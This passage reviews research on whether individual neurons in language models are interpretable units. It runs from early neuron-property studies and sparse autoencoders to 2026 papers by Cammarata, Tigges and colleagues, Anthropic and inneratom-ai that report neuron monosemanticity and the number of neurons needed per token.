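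Early studies typically started from a property and looked for the neurons associated with it. Saphra and Wiegreffe list several from 2017 to 2020, including a study of pretrained language models by Durrani and colleagues. These studies linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias or particular strings of text, and many confirmed their findings with interventions. But other researchers found that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Work on BERT in 2021 also showed that a neuron can seem to mean something different on another dataset. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron responds to.

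In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata counts the positive and negative values of each neuron separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open decoder from Alibaba, about 90% of these halves have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

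The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference between them doesn't reflect a change in neurons alone. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives firmer evidence from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's specialised feed-forward networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish a passage that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some had mixed roles.

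Anthropic's late-2026 result makes a different claim from Cammarata's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still contribute to the output in unrelated texts at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds *John* both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. That neuron would seem to represent unrelated concepts if described by the texts that activate it, but not if described by its output.

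Even if most neurons are understandable, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token.
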